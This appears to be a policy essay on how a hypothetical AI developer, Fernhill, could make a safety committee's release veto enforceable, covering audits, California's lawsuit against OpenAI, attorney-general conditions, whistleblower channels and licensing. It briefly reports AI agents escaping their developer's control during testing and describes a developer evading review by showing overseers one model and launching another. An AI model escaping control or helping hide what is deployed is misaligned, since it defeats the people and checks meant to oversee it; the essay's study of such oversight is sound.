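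In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in which four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, will assess OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring systems and the alignment of its models. The protocols cover secure work on OpenAI's premises, discussions with employees, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. This goes well beyond testing a finished product from outside, but the pilot is too new to have shown whether assessors can report something OpenAI would prefer to keep quiet. Staff from three of the four groups also co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*. They know the subject well, but their organizations stand to gain from more auditing.

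An audit can tell the committee or the public that Fernhill broke its charter. It can't stop the launch.

### State law

A state can punish a company, and California is trying to do so over the Hugging Face incident. Its attorney general opened a formal investigation in August 2026. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) announced a demand for evidence at the end of September, and the state sued in November.

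The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. The caption cites the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. This suggests a way to enforce a private promise. If Fernhill tells customers that an independent committee approves every frontier model, then launches one without approval, a state could argue that it deceived them. A published charter is therefore probably easier to enforce than a secret one.

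No court has ruled on California's allegations, and the case also shows how slow and difficult a lawsuit can be. The state sued four months after the attack, which would be too late for a committee that wants to stop a launch next week. California says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but has answered subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

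SB 53 does not require developers to have a release veto. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law by requiring companies to monitor models during training and evaluation. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems. Kimura warns that the requirement could protect OpenAI from smaller rivals, though he accepts that the safeguards may be necessary.

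### Conditions set by an attorney general

OpenAI's veto has firmer legal support than Fernhill's. Under the memorandum with the California Attorney General, the San Francisco Superior Court resolves disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone. OpenAI must promptly give the state the contract that sets out the safety committee's approval right, along with any important amendment. Senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. OpenAI must also give 21 days' notice of a planned change of control or certain planned changes to its charter, and the state can hire experts to review the plan at the nonprofit's expense.

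These conditions have had some effect. The memorandum required a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board, and OpenAI appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment, calls this the bare minimum, since the other nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. That is a fair complaint about independence, but OpenAI might have ignored the deadline if it had been only a promise to itself. The two delays that Kolter testified about are better evidence that the committee has real power, but they can't show that the conditions created that power, because OpenAI let the committee delay releases before the memorandum existed.

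Fernhill probably could not get the same support. The attorneys general had leverage because OpenAI began as a charity and needed them not to object to its restructuring. The Delaware Department of Justice explains that the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". An ordinary company has no such representative. Fernhill could instead sign a contract that gives an independent trust the right to see the committee's decisions and to ask a court to enforce them. This would be weaker, because the trust would need money, expert staff and trustees willing to sue.

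### Whistleblowers

Auditors, states and trusts all depend on somebody telling them where to look. *Certified Safe* cites Volkswagen, which equipped 11 million diesel vehicles with software that reduced emissions during laboratory tests but not in normal driving. When regulators asked questions, the company gave false or incomplete explanations. In August 2015 an employee ignored his supervisors' instructions and told regulators about the software, and Volkswagen admitted the truth soon afterwards. An AI developer could cheat similarly by sending the committee one version of a model and launching another.

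*Certified Safe* recommends stronger federal protection for whistleblowers in AI. SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger, but it offers no reward and might not protect someone who reports a launch that only broke Fernhill's charter. Fernhill's employees usually could not sue as the Neurontin whistleblower did, because a launch would not involve false bills to the government.

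OpenAI's directors learned of the GPT-4 test in India by accident, and Fernhill should not rely on luck. Its charter could give every employee a confidential way to contact the committee, forbid confidentiality agreements that prevent employees from using it, and let the committee pay rewards from its own budget. These measures are cheap and do not need a new law. But an employee who loses a career for reporting may need a court's protection as well as the employer's promise.

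### Would a government license work better?

If a private veto is hard to enforce, the obvious alternative is to require a government agency's approval for each frontier model. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined this idea in a 2024 paper, *An FDA for AI?* One of their arguments for it, quoted in *Certified Safe*, is that a regulator will probably set a higher bar for launching a product than the company would, which gives the company a reason to do more testing. But they doubted whether government decisions based on test results would be feasible for frontier AI.

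Carpenter and Ezell developed one difficulty further in *Dark Speculation*. FDA reviewers who worry that a drug damages the liver know what liver damage looks like and how to measure it, so the main question is how often the drug will cause it. With frontier AI, some of the worst harms may be ones that nobody has imagined, and testing can't estimate the chance of a harm that nobody has thought to test for. The paper proposes that one group write detailed scenarios of possible disasters and a separate group of insurance experts estimate how likely and costly each would be. Fernhill's committee could do this on a small scale before each review.

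*Certified Safe*, published in the same month as *An FDA for AI?*, is more optimistic about licensing. The regulator it describes would have to approve a large model before training and again before release. But it concedes that companies could evade licensing, and rates unauthorized deployment, including use inside the company, as one of the hardest problems. A license would add legal penalties, but companies could still avoid a review.

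Later writers disagree about whether licensing is lawful and wise. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that an approval system would generally survive a constitutional challenge. Caputo warns that bottlenecks in AI development would keep useful systems from the public and help large companies capture their regulators. In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, Lyons (2026) expects mandatory vetting to add little security while harming innovation and competition.

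In May 2026, Kevin Hassett, a senior White House economic adviser, compared a planned system for frontier models to the FDA. The order Trump signed in June rejected that approach. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* cites a clause stating that nothing in the order authorizes mandatory licensing or approval before release.

What followed was less voluntary in practice. When Anthropic widened access to its Fable and Mythos models, the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using them, and Anthropic shut the models down because it could not enforce the ban. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* reports that the government and the industry had no agreed standard for judging the severity of a "jailbreak", a way to defeat a model's safeguards. OpenAI also delayed GPT-5.6, reportedly at the White House's request. Altman called the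 process productive, while the White House denied that it had approved or disapproved the release.

Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*, opposes FDA-style approval but argues that this informal system may be worse. A formal regulator would have to publish its reasons and hear appeals, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate privately over unpublished standards. Görgen, who is far more sympathetic to regulation, similarly notes that Congress created the FDA, the public can comment on its rules, and companies can challenge its decisions in court.

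Their criticism also applies to a private committee. If Fernhill's committee blocks F5 without explaining why, the engineers won't know what to fix, and management will have a better excuse for going around the committee. The committee should publish its standards and give written reasons for each refusal. An appeal is harder to design, because a board that can overrule the committee takes away its veto. Fernhill could instead leave the decision with the committee, but let management submit new evidence and require the committee to answer within a week.
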